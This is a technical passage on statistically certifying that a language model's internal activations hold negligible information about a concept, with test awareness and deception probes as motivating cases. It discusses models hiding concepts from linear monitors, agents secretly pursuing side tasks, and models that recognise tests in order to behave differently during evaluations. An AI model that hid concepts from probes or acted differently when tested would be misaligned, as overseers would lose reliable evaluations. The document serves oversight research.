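The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and assume that the label depends smoothly on the activation. In the simplest version, the probability of a yes label differs between two activations by at most a fixed constant times the distance between them. Nearby activations then serve as approximate repeats, and the assumption excludes the scrambling rule that turns every change of wording into a new coin toss.

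To see what the assumption excludes, consider a single coordinate x, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and let the probability of a yes label be

½ + ½ sin(2πmx)

for some whole number m. The information is 1 − ln 2 = 0.307 nats for every m. With m = 1, the label is mostly yes in the left half and mostly no in the right half, and a few dozen examples would show it. With m in the billions, 10,000 examples look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know m.

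Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020) proved a general version of this in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*. For any valid test of independence on continuous data, and any sufficiently small strength of dependence, there is some dependence of that strength that the test detects hardly more often than its false-alarm rate. A different valid test, built for that particular dependence, would find it with a moderate sample. So the data may well be sufficient, as in the parity example, but it is difficult to know which dependence to test for. They address this by breaking the dependence down into waves, penalising higher-frequency waves more heavily, and assuming that the total penalty stays below some limit.

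Smoothness helps little in high dimensions. Lee and Barber cite the standard result that, with the simple assumption above and a known constant, intervals for the label's probability shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)). For 10,000 prompts this factor is 0.046 with one coordinate and 0.998 with 4,096. Halving the intervals would take 2^4,098 times as many prompts. Entropy estimates have the same problem. Han, Jiao and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal rates of entropy estimation over Lipschitz balls*, found that the best achievable error for densities of smoothness s, with s at most 2, is of the order of

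(n ln n)^(−s/(s + d)) + n^(−1/2).

With s = 2 and 10,000 samples, this is about 0.01 for one coordinate and 1.0 for 4,096 coordinates. To get a useful result, the team would also have to assume that only a few directions matter. Neural estimators need a similar assumption to work well.

The team also can't check smoothness on the same data. If a smooth curve fits 10,000 examples, the same curve with a ripple much finer than the gaps between the examples fits them too. Comparing the labels of neighbouring activations can reveal roughness at the scale of those gaps but not at finer scales, and the gaps are usually large in 4,096 dimensions. Lee and Barber note that the intervals shrink only if one knows the degree of smoothness beforehand.

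Berrett and colleagues' test shuffles the labels, so a mistaken smoothness assumption does not raise its false-alarm rate. The mistake can still make the test miss a dependence, in which case a certificate of absence would be false.

### Known by construction or only hoped for

A team that builds a bottleneck knows how many codes it allows, and a team that adds noise knows the noise's variance. It can even know the signal's strength without data. Many models rescale each activation before passing it on, which keeps its length below some limit r. The variances of the coordinates then add up to at most r², so noise of variance σ² added after this step gives

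I(S;R + B) ≤ (d/2) ln(1 + r²/(dσ²))

for every distribution of prompts. Estimating the variances from sample prompts, as *PAC Privacy* does, may permit less noise, but the bound then applies only to prompts drawn like the sample. These guarantees also hold for a model that training has taught to hide a concept, provided that the noise or the bottleneck stays in place and no information can go around it.

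Smoothness, concentration in a few cells and dependence on only a few directions are unverified assumptions about what training produced. They may be reasonable for an ordinary model, but a model that hid a concept in a very irregular code would violate them, and the team's samples would not show it. An upper bound below H(C) for an unmodified language model has to rely on one of these assumptions, unless the label varies between runs of the same prompt, which would let the team create repeats.

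## Certifying absence for a restricted family of probes

A team can limit its claim to a specified family of probes instead of making assumptions about the model. Reading the stored list of random labels takes a lookup table with perhaps a billion entries, which a linear probe with bounded weights cannot reproduce. Such probes can predict the list no better than the fair coin, so a low upper bound is correct for both.

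### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined the quantity that such a claim bounds. They start from a predictive family V, a set of probes that each turn an activation into probabilities for the label. The family must allow "optional ignorance": for any prediction that a member can make, some member makes that prediction whatever the activation is. A linear probe ignores the activation when its weights are all zero and only the constant b remains. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that the family can reach,

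H_V(C|R) = inf E[−ln q(C|R)] over all probes q in V,

and H_V(C) is the lowest loss it can reach while ignoring the activation. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|R).

For a balanced label, H_V(C) is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so the usable information is 0.693 nats minus the loss of the best probe in the family V. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be lower but never negative.

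Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when someone processes the data. Xu and colleagues give the example of an opponent's messages encrypted with RSA. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain text carry the same mutual information about the opponent's plans. But for a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information, while the plain text contains plenty. Decryption is only a calculation on the encrypted text, so the data processing inequality fails for usable information.

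A network's layers can act like decryption, making a concept readable to a family of probes that could not read it at an earlier layer. Usable information can therefore distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, which mutual information cannot do when the prompt determines the label. For the same reason, a certificate for one layer does not cover later layers.

### The finite-sample guarantee

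To estimate usable information, Xu and colleagues apply the definition to a sample. They take the lowest average loss that any member of the family reaches on the N examples and subtract it from the lowest that a constant guess reaches. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate is wrong by at most

4ℜ + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

Here B is the largest absolute value that a log-probability can take. ℜ is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely, on average, its log-probabilities can match N random signs. It is large for a family that can fit noise.

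Suppose the team rescales its activations to have length at most 1, and considers logistic probes whose weights have length at most 5. (The constant b counts as the weight on an extra coordinate that never varies.) The weighted sum then lies between −5 and 5, so the largest possible loss is B = ln(1 + e⁵) = 5.007 nats. A standard result bounds ℜ by the weight limit divided by √N, or 5/√N. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.025 and √(2 ln 40) is 2.716, so the error is at most

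(4 × 5 + 2 × 5.007 × 2.716)/√N = (20 + 27.2)/√N ≈ 47/√N nats.

With 10,000 prompts, this is 0.47 nats, about two thirds of the maximum for a yes/no label. Reducing it to 0.05 nats takes about 890,000 prompts. The formula does not depend on the number of coordinates, so 4,096 coordinates require no more prompts than ten would.

The bound is loose for three reasons. It allows for losses as high as 5 nats, although a probe that extracts almost no information has losses close to 0.693 on nearly every example. It also allows for errors in both entropies, although the team balanced the labels and so knows that H_V(C) is ln 2. Finally, it limits errors in both directions, although an absence claim only requires a limit on how far the usable information is underestimated.

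A simpler argument gives a tighter one-sided bound. Let q* be the best probe in the family for the whole distribution. The probe that fits the sample best has, by definition, at least as low a loss on the sample as q*. Since q* does not depend on the sample, its average loss there is an ordinary average of independent values within a range of 5 nats. Hoeffding's inequality then implies, with 95% confidence, that this average exceeds its true value by at most 5√(ln 20/(2N)) = 6.1/√N. So the usable information is at most

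(ln 2 − lowest training loss) + 6.1/√N.

For 10,000 prompts, the added term is 0.061 nats. Overfitting lowers the training loss, which raises the bound and makes it more conservative.

### What the weight limit hides

Both bounds depend on the weight limit, and a limit of 5 can be far too strict. Suppose each of the 4,096 coordinates is +1/64 or −1/64 at random, so that the activation has length 1, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. The best probe puts all its weight of 5 on that coordinate. Its weighted sum is only ±0.078, so its probabilities stay close to 50% and it extracts 0.038 nats. With a margin of 0.05 nats, the team could correctly certify that every probe in this family extracts only a negligible amount of information, even though the first coordinate fully determines the label.

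A weight limit of 100 would raise the extracted information to 0.50 nats. But the added term in the one-sided bound grows in proportion to the limit, reaching 1.2 nats for 10,000 prompts, which is more than the label's entropy. Without any limit, a linear probe could almost always fit 8,000 random labels perfectly, so the information measured on the training data would be 0.693 nats whatever the true value. The team therefore has to justify its limit, for instance by how strongly the model's later weights can amplify a direction in the activation. Several layers in a row can amplify it more than one layer can.

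### Why one trained probe does not bound its family

Many researchers instead use the held-out score of a probe they have trained. The best probe in the family does at least as well, so this score is only a lower bound on the usable information, up to sampling error.

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, propose tests of whether a dataset's inputs contain usable information about its outputs. They fine-tune a language model with and without the input and compare the two on held-out data. If the difference is below 0.01 bits, the dataset passes the test for "no usable information". They acknowledge that training may not find the best network, but they describe their estimate as boundedly close to the true value, citing a theorem by Xu and colleagues. That theorem is about the best fit to the sample, which they do not have. Their threshold is reasonable for flagging problems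 in a dataset, but it would not support a certificate.

A held-out score can be precise and still far too low. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict where a model does worse than its confidence suggests. For a small Qwen model with 896 coordinates, the score stayed near the floor with fewer than 450 training examples per coordinate (about 400,000 in total), even though runs with different random seeds agreed closely. With more than 600 per coordinate, it rose well above the floor. The standing example has two training examples per coordinate. A clearer signal would need fewer examples than Carmichael's did, but close agreement between runs is not evidence that a probe has had enough data.

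A probe's result also depends on its training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted linear probes for truth on contexts in which the model had complied, and their AUROC in the deceptive setting was near zero. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the same layer. An AUROC near zero means the probe ranks almost every true-false pair in the wrong order, so reversing its sign would have given a nearly perfect probe from the same family.

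*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear probes for deception. The best single probe improved on the baseline by 0.032 AUROC, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved on it by 0.108. Choosing probes after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat. Even so, the failure of one deception probe is weak evidence about what linear probes in general could detect.

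### Linear guardedness

The whole family of linear probes can be checked without training any of them. *LEACE* (2023) proved that, under any convex loss, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. This condition is called linear guardedness. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several outputs is never more than the average of their losses, as with log loss.

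The proof that equal averages are enough takes three steps:

1. Take any linear probe. By convexity (Jensen's inequality), its average loss on the yes examples is at least its loss at the average yes activation.
2. The same is true of the no examples and the average no activation.
3. If the two averages are the same point, the probe has a single output there, so its loss is at least that of a constant guess.

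Conversely, suppose the averages differ and the label is balanced. Then a probe with small weights in the direction of the difference has a log loss slightly below ln 2, the loss from guessing.

The theorem turns a claim about infinitely many probes into a claim about two averages. It also has a useful approximate version. Replacing every activation by the average for its label, as in the proof, shows that for a balanced label and log loss

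I_V(R→C) ≤ (weight limit) × D/4.

With a weight limit of 5, a distance D of at most 0.04 guarantees at most 0.05 nats. The team must still show from a finite sample that D is this small, which usually takes far fewer than 890,000 prompts. If D is exactly zero, the weight limit does not matter.

A linear score can still predict a guarded concept well by some measures. Suppose all the no activations are at 0 along some direction, while 90% of the yes activations are at +0.1 and 10% are at −0.9, and the other directions carry no information about the concept. Both classes average zero, so no linear probe beats guessing in log loss. Yet position along this direction has an AUROC of 0.9, and the rule "yes if above 0.05" is right 95% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to accuracy or AUROC because neither is a convex loss. A certificate based on guardedness must therefore specify the loss, and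 a team that wants to rule out a high AUROC needs another argument.

The averages must also be equal in the population, and equality in the sample does not ensure this. The LEACE method edits activations as little as possible to make the averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the outputs of four image models for 85 pairs of facial attributes. On the images used for the edit, a fitted linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, the average AUROC of linear probes was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model.

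### Which family the model's own layers require

A team should choose a family of probes that covers what the rest of the model can extract. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component being studied. To measure how much grammatical information an attention head could extract, they used an attention head as the probe. They estimated that English sentences carry 31.2 bits about their grammatical structure, and the probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT. A more restricted type of probe used in earlier studies extracted only 23 bits. A family slightly more restricted than the model's own components can therefore miss a good deal of information that those components could extract.

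BERT's actual attention heads produced nothing closely resembling the grammatical structure, so the model may not use all that it could extract. This gap does not weaken an absence claim, because a component cannot use more than the best member of its family can extract. But Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute that best member. They approximate it by training, which again gives only a lower bound on what the family can extract.

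A probe family that could imitate all the later layers at once would be too large to certify. A probe with billions of weights can memorise 10,000 labels, which would push the training reading to 0.693 nats, and the one-sided bound would then exclude nothing.

Linear probes are a compromise between coverage and provability. They match a language model's last step, which is linear up to the final conversion into probabilities. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory that the architecture's constraints also explain why linear probes succeed at earlier layers. There is also experimental support. *LEACE* removed the linearly readable information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. This raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The models seem to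 depend heavily on this information, although the edit may have damaged other information too, since a cruder edit raised the loss to 3.24.

This does not show that models depend only on linearly readable information, since a single hidden layer can compare the signs of two coordinates. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

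### Linear and nonlinear probes in 2026

When a concept is easy to find, the choice of family often makes little difference. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe to detect knowingly false statements, then tested them on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. On most of the larger models, the four kinds were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes reached 0.89, small networks reading the same token reached 0.94, and two kinds of probe that combine many tokens and layers reached 0.98. Because these last two kinds also used more inputs, part of the difference may come from information at other positions.

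Agreement on easy concepts doesn't help a team whose linear probes have found nothing, and the evidence for that situation is mixed. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with small networks on three language models and found both near chance on the hardest concepts. It concludes that a more expressive probe would not detect these concepts either. That seems too strong, because the trained networks may not be the best in their family.

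*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried increasingly flexible decoders on 72 combinations of model and task. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's own output weights to an earlier activation, and it failed in 11 cases. A version with adjusted scales and offsets succeeded in one of these, and a small network succeeded in five more. Every decoder failed in the remaining five, but adding the relevant vector to the activations still steered the model's behaviour, so the later layers could evidently use something that the decoders missed.

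The paper also reports a control for the opposite error, in which the same network was trained on randomly reassigned labels. For the colour of objects, the network's success rate was between 0.82 and 0.88 on the real labels, but between 0.88 and 0.99 on the random ones. The apparent success came from the network's flexibility, and without the control the paper would have reported it as a discovery.

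The gap between linear and nonlinear probes is widest when someone has deliberately removed the linear signal. In He, Li and colleagues' experiment, linear probes barely beat chance on the edited data, but small networks recovered the facial attributes with an average AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903. This case is not typical, because ordinary training doesn't aim to remove the linear signal, but a similar gap might appear in a model under pressure to evade linear monitors.

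### Larger families and exact optimisation

Adding probes to a family never reduces the usable information about a balanced label. A certificate for one family therefore covers every smaller family within it, but provides no upper bound for a larger one. For example, a linear probe cannot detect the parity of 20 signs, but a probe from a larger family could. Xu and colleagues found the same problem among neural networks. On three datasets common in fairness research, they trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of networks. The representations usually hid it well from that family, but other families extracted more information about it. *LEACE* notes that in the worst case a representation could encode a concept cryptographically, and then no practical probe would find it.

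A team might respond by certifying small neural networks directly, but the one-sided bound needs the lowest training loss in the whole family. For logistic probes the loss is a convex function of the weights, so it has no false minima, and the team can even check how close it has come. If w is the current weight vector and g is the gradient of the training loss there, the loss is at most

w·g + 5|g|

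above the minimum for a weight limit of 5, because a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. The team can add this amount to its bound and stop training when it is negligible.

Neural networks generally offer no such check. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses usable information to study how AI systems respond to text, states that with large model families one simply assumes training has found the optimum. That assumption can fail even for small networks. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that a network with two hidden layers did worse than logistic regression on simple word-count data. Such a network can imitate logistic regression, so the best one would have done at least as well.

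The team can go beyond linear probes by adding fixed nonlinear features, such as the products of all pairs of coordinates. The loss of a logistic probe on these features is still convex in its weights. The guardedness theorem also still applies, so no such probe beats guessing if and only if the yes and no activations have the same average for every coordinate and every product. With 4,096 coordinates there are more than 8 million products, but the vector of products still has length at most 1, so neither bound grows.

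However, the weight limit is even more restrictive for a probe on products of coordinates. Suppose the coordinates are ±1/64 and the label is whether two of them have the same sign. Their product determines the label but is only ±1/4,096, so with a weight limit of 5, the best probe on the products extracts less than 0.001 nats.

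## Testing whether the remaining signal is negligible

Even for linear probes with bounded weights, a finite sample can show only that the usable information is below some margin, not that it is exactly zero. The usual tool is an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the usable information is at least as large as the margin. Rejecting that hypothesis supports the claim that the information is negligible.

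### Why "not significantly above chance" is not enough

Suppose a fixed probe, trained on other data, classifies 512 of 1,000 balanced examples correctly. Random guessing would do at least this well 23% of the time, so the result is not significantly above chance. But a probe with a true accuracy of 53% would get 512 or fewer right 13% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that accuracy either. Tests on small samples can easily miss a real signal. With 50 examples, a probe with a true accuracy of 60% would fail to reach significance about two times in three.

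Non-significant results are commonly misread as "no effect". *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* examined ten journals and estimated that 81% of the articles discussing a non-significant effect may have made this mistake. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one.

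A score close to chance has a similar problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) edited representations of short biographies to remove gender, then tested them with three further kinds of probe. These guessed the gender correctly 54.3% to 56.8% of the time, while always guessing the more common gender would have been right 53.7% of the time. Whether the largest gap, 3.1 points, is negligible depends on what a model could do with the remaining signal, which the comparison with the baseline doesn't show.

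### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream much as the original does. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the procedure, called two one-sided tests or TOST:

1. Choose a lower and an upper bound between which any effect counts as negligible.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true effect is at or below the lower bound.
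3. Test the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper bound.
4. Conclude equivalence if both tests reject at the 5% level.

The two one-sided tests give the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. For generic drugs, the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average effects must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

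Information cannot be negative, so an absence claim needs only the upper test. The team calculates a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound and checks whether it is below the margin. Accuracy, however, can fall below chance, and a probe that is right 45% of the time is as informative as one that is right 55% of the time, because its answers can be reversed. The upper test is enough for a claim about how well the probe performs as it stands, but a claim about the information in its guesses needs both the upper and lower tests.

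For the probe that scored 51.2%, the standard error is √(0.512 × 0.488/1,000) = 0.0158, so the upper bound is

0.512 + 1.645 × 0.0158 = 0.538.

If the team had set a margin of 52%, it could not certify the probe. To pass, the probe would have had to score below 49.4%, which a guessing probe does only about 35% of the time. The experiment was therefore too small from the start. If the true accuracy is 50%, an 80% chance of passing requires

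n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.02² ≈ 3,900 examples,

where 0.842 is the normal quantile for 80% power. Testing both sides raises this to about 5,400. If the true accuracy is 51%, the distance to the margin is half as large, and even the one-sided test needs about 15,500.

With enough data, an effect can be both statistically significant and negligible. A probe that scored 50.6% on 100,000 examples would be clearly better than chance, but its upper bound would be 50.9%, well within the margin.

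### Paired comparisons and compressed models

In 2026, equivalence tests came into use for compressed language models. Developers often release these models with the claim that compression has barely affected quality. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims in papers, model cards and vendors' documents, and found that none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

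Singh also analysed 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, item by item. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. The data were enough to certify a difference of less than 2 percentage points in only 4.9% of comparisons for older compressed models and 17.2% for newer ones. Most of the rest showed no significant difference either, so they were inconclusive.

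When both models answer the same items, the number of items needed depends on how often exactly one of the two is right. If this share is p and the margin is m, Singh's formula is

n = p × (1.645 + 0.842)² / m².

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the models typically disagree on 14% of items, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 items. GPQA is harder but requires only 749, because the models disagree on a smaller share of its items. These numbers are somewhat too low for their stated purpose. They use the quantile 0.842, which gives 80% power for one side. A test of both sides would succeed only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% on MMLU would require about 3,000 items.

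The same formula applies when a team compares a probe on the trained network with one on a randomised copy. If one probe is right and the other wrong on 40% of prompts, the team needs about 6,200 prompts to show that the trained network's probe is less than 2 percentage points more accurate.

If the claim is about a training method rather than one set of weights, testing it requires more training runs, and adding prompts does not help. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines two training methods whose AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, with two training runs for each. The chance of certifying that their AUROCs differed by less than 0.01 was only about 3%. Reaching 80% would take about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were equally good. A developer who wants a certificate to cover future models trained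 in the same way faces the same problem.

### A test for all linear probes

Showing that one fixed probe finds negligible signal does not show that every probe in its family would. Suppose the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.55. A probe fitted to the running example's 8,000 training prompts could easily have a true accuracy of only 50.4%, because noise in 4,096 coordinates would obscure the right direction. The team can avoid this problem by testing the distance between the average yes and average no activations, which does not require finding the best probe.

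Assume that the activations for each label follow a Gaussian distribution, and that both distributions have the same known covariance matrix Σ (which describes how the coordinates vary and how they vary together). With μ₁ and μ₀ for the true averages, the standardised distance between them is

δ = √((μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)).

Under these assumptions, no probe can outperform the best linear probe. Its AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to δ = 0.178 and an accuracy of 53.5%.

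With n examples per class and sample averages m₁ and m₀, the test statistic is

T = (n/2) (m₁ − m₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀).

It follows a chi-squared distribution with 4,096 degrees of freedom, shifted upward by an amount that depends on λ = nδ²/2. Its mean is 4,096 + λ and its variance is 2 × (4,096 + 2λ). With 20,000 examples per class, the calculation is:

1. At the margin, λ = 20,000 × 0.0316/2 = 316, so T averages 4,412 with a standard deviation of 97.
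2. The team certifies the model if T is below 4,412 − 1.645 × 97 = 4,252. At the margin this happens 5% of the time, and beyond it less often.
3. If the true averages are equal, T averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of 90.5. The cut-off is then 1.72 standard deviations above the mean, so the model passes about 96% of the time.

With the 5,000 examples per class in the running example, a model with no difference would pass only 21% of the time. For 80% power, 14,800 per class would be enough.

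The test needs this many examples mostly because of the number of dimensions. Testing one direction chosen in advance would take about 820 examples per class for 95% power. Each additional coordinate adds noise to T, so the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. *Private High-Dimensional Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives this rate as √d/δ² for d coordinates, apart from the extra examples needed to keep the samples private. The rate holds even when the test must also pass models at up to half the margin, which in the example would take about 27,000 examples per class. A better test is unlikely to reduce this number much. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) proves that no test has more worst-case power than tests of this kind for detecting a difference in means when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

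Finding the best probe when its signal is weak would take still more data. For d-dimensional data without correlations, *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) shows that one can estimate the error of the best linear classifier from a number of samples proportional to √d, whereas finding a good approximation to that classifier takes a number proportional to d.

### When the covariance is unknown

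In practice the team has to estimate Σ, usually from the same activations, and inverting the estimate exaggerates distances. With 40,000 activations in total, T would average about 4,560 even if the true averages were equal, so a harmless model would almost always fail. Hotelling's test corrects for this by using an F distribution instead of a chi-squared distribution. The correction leaves some extra noise, which raises the required number of examples by roughly 5 to 8%, to about 20,600 per class for 95% power.

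The problem gets much worse as the total number of examples approaches the number of coordinates, and with fewer than 4,096 examples the estimated matrix has no inverse. *Testing the Deviation of a High-dimensional Mean* (Chen, Liu and Yao, 2026) develops an equivalence test for data with about as many dimensions as samples. Its margin applies to the ordinary distance between averages, so the test does not require inverting the covariance matrix. The test adds up many terms and sets the sign of each based on the running total. The total tends to stay near zero if the true distance exceeds the margin and to drift away from zero otherwise.

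The linear guardedness bound also uses the ordinary distance D. In that bound, a D of at most 0.04 guaranteed at most 0.05 nats for activations of length at most 1 and a weight limit of 5. According to *Nonasymptotic one- and two-sample tests in high dimension with unknown covariance structure* (Blanchard and Fermanian, 2021), the number of examples such a test needs depends on the largest variance in any direction and on an effective dimension, which is low when a few directions hold most of the variance. If the true averages are equal and the covariance is known, the test needs about 100 examples per class when the variance is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, and about 16,000 per class when it all lies in one direction.

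The test is easy to run in the first case because the claim is weak. If the variance is spread evenly, a distance of 0.04 corresponds to δ = 2.56, and a linear probe without a weight limit would have an AUROC of 0.96.

The standardised distance avoids that problem but relies on the Gaussian assumption. For other distributions, two classes with equal averages can still have a high AUROC, as in the earlier example, where it was 0.9. The test then certifies only that the averages are close.

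### Tests of approximate independence

Other tests check for any difference between the yes and no activations, including differences that leave the averages unchanged. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two classes' average values for any function in a chosen smooth family. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The paper compares two ways of setting the test's cut-off, a normal approximation and bootstrapping (resampling the data). The normal approximation has more power, but it can falsely certify too many models when the margin is small. Bootstrapping controls this error better.

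Dette and Kroll (2024), in *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations*, use distance correlation, which is based on whether examples that are far apart in one variable also tend to be far apart in the other. Their main test detects dependence above a threshold, but they also give the reverse test, which can establish that the distance correlation is below it. In their simulations, the reverse test needed larger samples to reach reasonable power.

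The theorem that rules out distribution-free upper bounds on information still applies to both methods. For a very long stored list of random labels, both measures are close to zero, and a test could correctly certify that they are, even though the activations carry 0.693 nats of information.

The size of the margin is also hard to interpret. In the earlier example, where the sign of one of 4,096 equally variable coordinates determines the label, the distance correlation is only about 1/64, or 0.016, by Dette and Kroll's definition. That model would pass a test with a margin of 0.05, even though such a margin might look strict.

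The result is easier to interpret if the team has sorted the activations into a few cells. *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (Ostrovski, 2026) presents a test of whether the observed table of cells and labels is close to what independence would produce. With four equally common cells, a balanced yes/no label and 10,000 examples, the test has 90% power to show that the typical relative deviation from independence is below 3.8%, or about 0.0007 nats. The interval of Stefani and colleagues could not get below 0.27 nats with the same number of examples and only two cells.

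Part of the improvement comes from a weaker guarantee. Ostrovski's error rates are approximate, and in simulations one version produced false certificates up to 13% of the time instead of 5%. The worst cases had a category that almost never occurred, so the test is least reliable for rare concepts.

### Choosing the margin

A margin in nats means little until one translates it into something a model could do. For a balanced label, Pinsker's inequality implies that if the activations carry at most ε nats, no probe can be right more often than

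1/2 + √(ε/2).

For ε = 0.01 this is 57%. To keep every probe below 52%, the margin has to be 0.0008 nats.

Tomek and colleagues recommend choosing the margin from the consequences of a wrong decision. For test awareness, one consequence is that a model's behaviour during tests misrepresents its behaviour in use. If the model's behaviour depends on the label only through R, the inequality also implies that the rate of any behaviour can differ between test prompts and ordinary ones by at most √(2ε). A margin of 0.01 nats would allow a difference of 14 percentage points. By comparison, the added line in peralice's experiment changed Claude Fable 5.2's rate of illicit shortcuts by 27 points. If a developer wants the measured rate of misbehaviour to be within 1 point of the real one, the margin has to be 0.00005 nats, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50.5%. Checking even one fixed probe against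 that margin takes about 62,000 examples.

An average can also be low even though the model is certain in a few cases. Suppose a probe recognises one test prompt in ten without error and cannot distinguish the others from ordinary prompts. Its AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A margin of 0.01 nats is stricter, but it still allows the model to recognise nearly 3% of test prompts with certainty. That may be too many if recognising a few important tests is enough to pass an evaluation.

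Researchers often base the margin on the precision of their experiment instead. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compared methods for making an image classifier forget a class and set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance. It gave two reasons: results varied by about 3 to 4 points between random seeds, and differences below 5 points would not matter to an attacker. Only the second reason justifies calling the difference negligible, since a noisier experiment would not make a leak less harmful.

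When there is no theoretical or practical reason for a particular margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. Liu and Gandy propose a similar rule for their bootstrap tests. This rule may be reasonable for exploratory research, but it is a poor one for safety claims, because a team that collected fewer prompts would get a wider margin.

### Rare concepts

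A fixed margin can be meaningless for a rare concept. If a concept is present in 1 of 10,000 contexts, the entropy of its label is

−(0.0001 × log₂ 0.0001 + 0.9999 × log₂ 0.9999) = 0.0015 bits.

If a concept is present in 0.01% of inputs, its label has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits, and the activations cannot carry more information about the label than that. A margin of 0.01 bits would therefore pass a model that encodes the concept perfectly, and the team would not need to collect data to know the result. Accuracy is no better as a measure, because always answering "no" is right 99.99% of the time.

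One remedy is to set the margin as a fraction of the label's entropy. At 1%, the margin would be 0.000015 bits. But 10,000 randomly chosen contexts would contain one positive example on average, and none 37% of the time, so the estimate would be far too noisy.

A better remedy is to deliberately collect positive examples, balance the classes and set the margin for the balanced data. The team then has to specify this artificial distribution in the certificate. They also need to know where to find positive examples, and the test doesn't cover kinds of context they never sampled.

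### Margins chosen after the data

A team that finds an upper bound of 53.8% might then set its margin at 54% and claim to have chosen it in advance. The bound would still be valid, but the margin would no longer reflect an independent judgement of what is negligible.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should report the bound instead of a verdict. A reader who can tolerate 55% and one who can tolerate only 51% could then both use the result. Earlier critics objected that if the margin is set to the bound calculated from the data, the data always pass, and an identical repeat of the study would meet that margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound supports better decisions than a verdict at a margin nobody can justify. Their reply is convincing for a published certificate, but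 a developer deciding whether to deploy a model still needs a threshold and should set it before seeing the bound.

The team also has to fix the confidence level in advance. The probe that scored 51.2% meets the 52% margin at a confidence level of 69%, but if the team searched for a level at which the probe would pass, the 69% no longer has its usual meaning. Koobs and Koning allow such searches by using e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. With them, the team can choose the level after seeing the result, but the guarantee limits the error relative to the chosen level only on average.

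A related mistake is to estimate the margin from data and then treat it as exact. *A Multivariate Equivalence Test Based on Mahalanobis Distance with a Data-Driven Margin* (2024) found that ignoring the uncertainty in the margin contributes to poor control of false certificates. A team that used a randomised network's probe score as its margin would face this problem, because that score also has sampling error.

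### Testing every layer

A claim about a whole model has to cover many layers. If the team tests 32 layers and issues a certificate only when every layer passes at the 5% level, it doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. If at least one layer exceeds the margin, the team would issue a false certificate only if that layer passed by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Knopov and Shvai apply the same intersection-union principle to the two halves of TOST.

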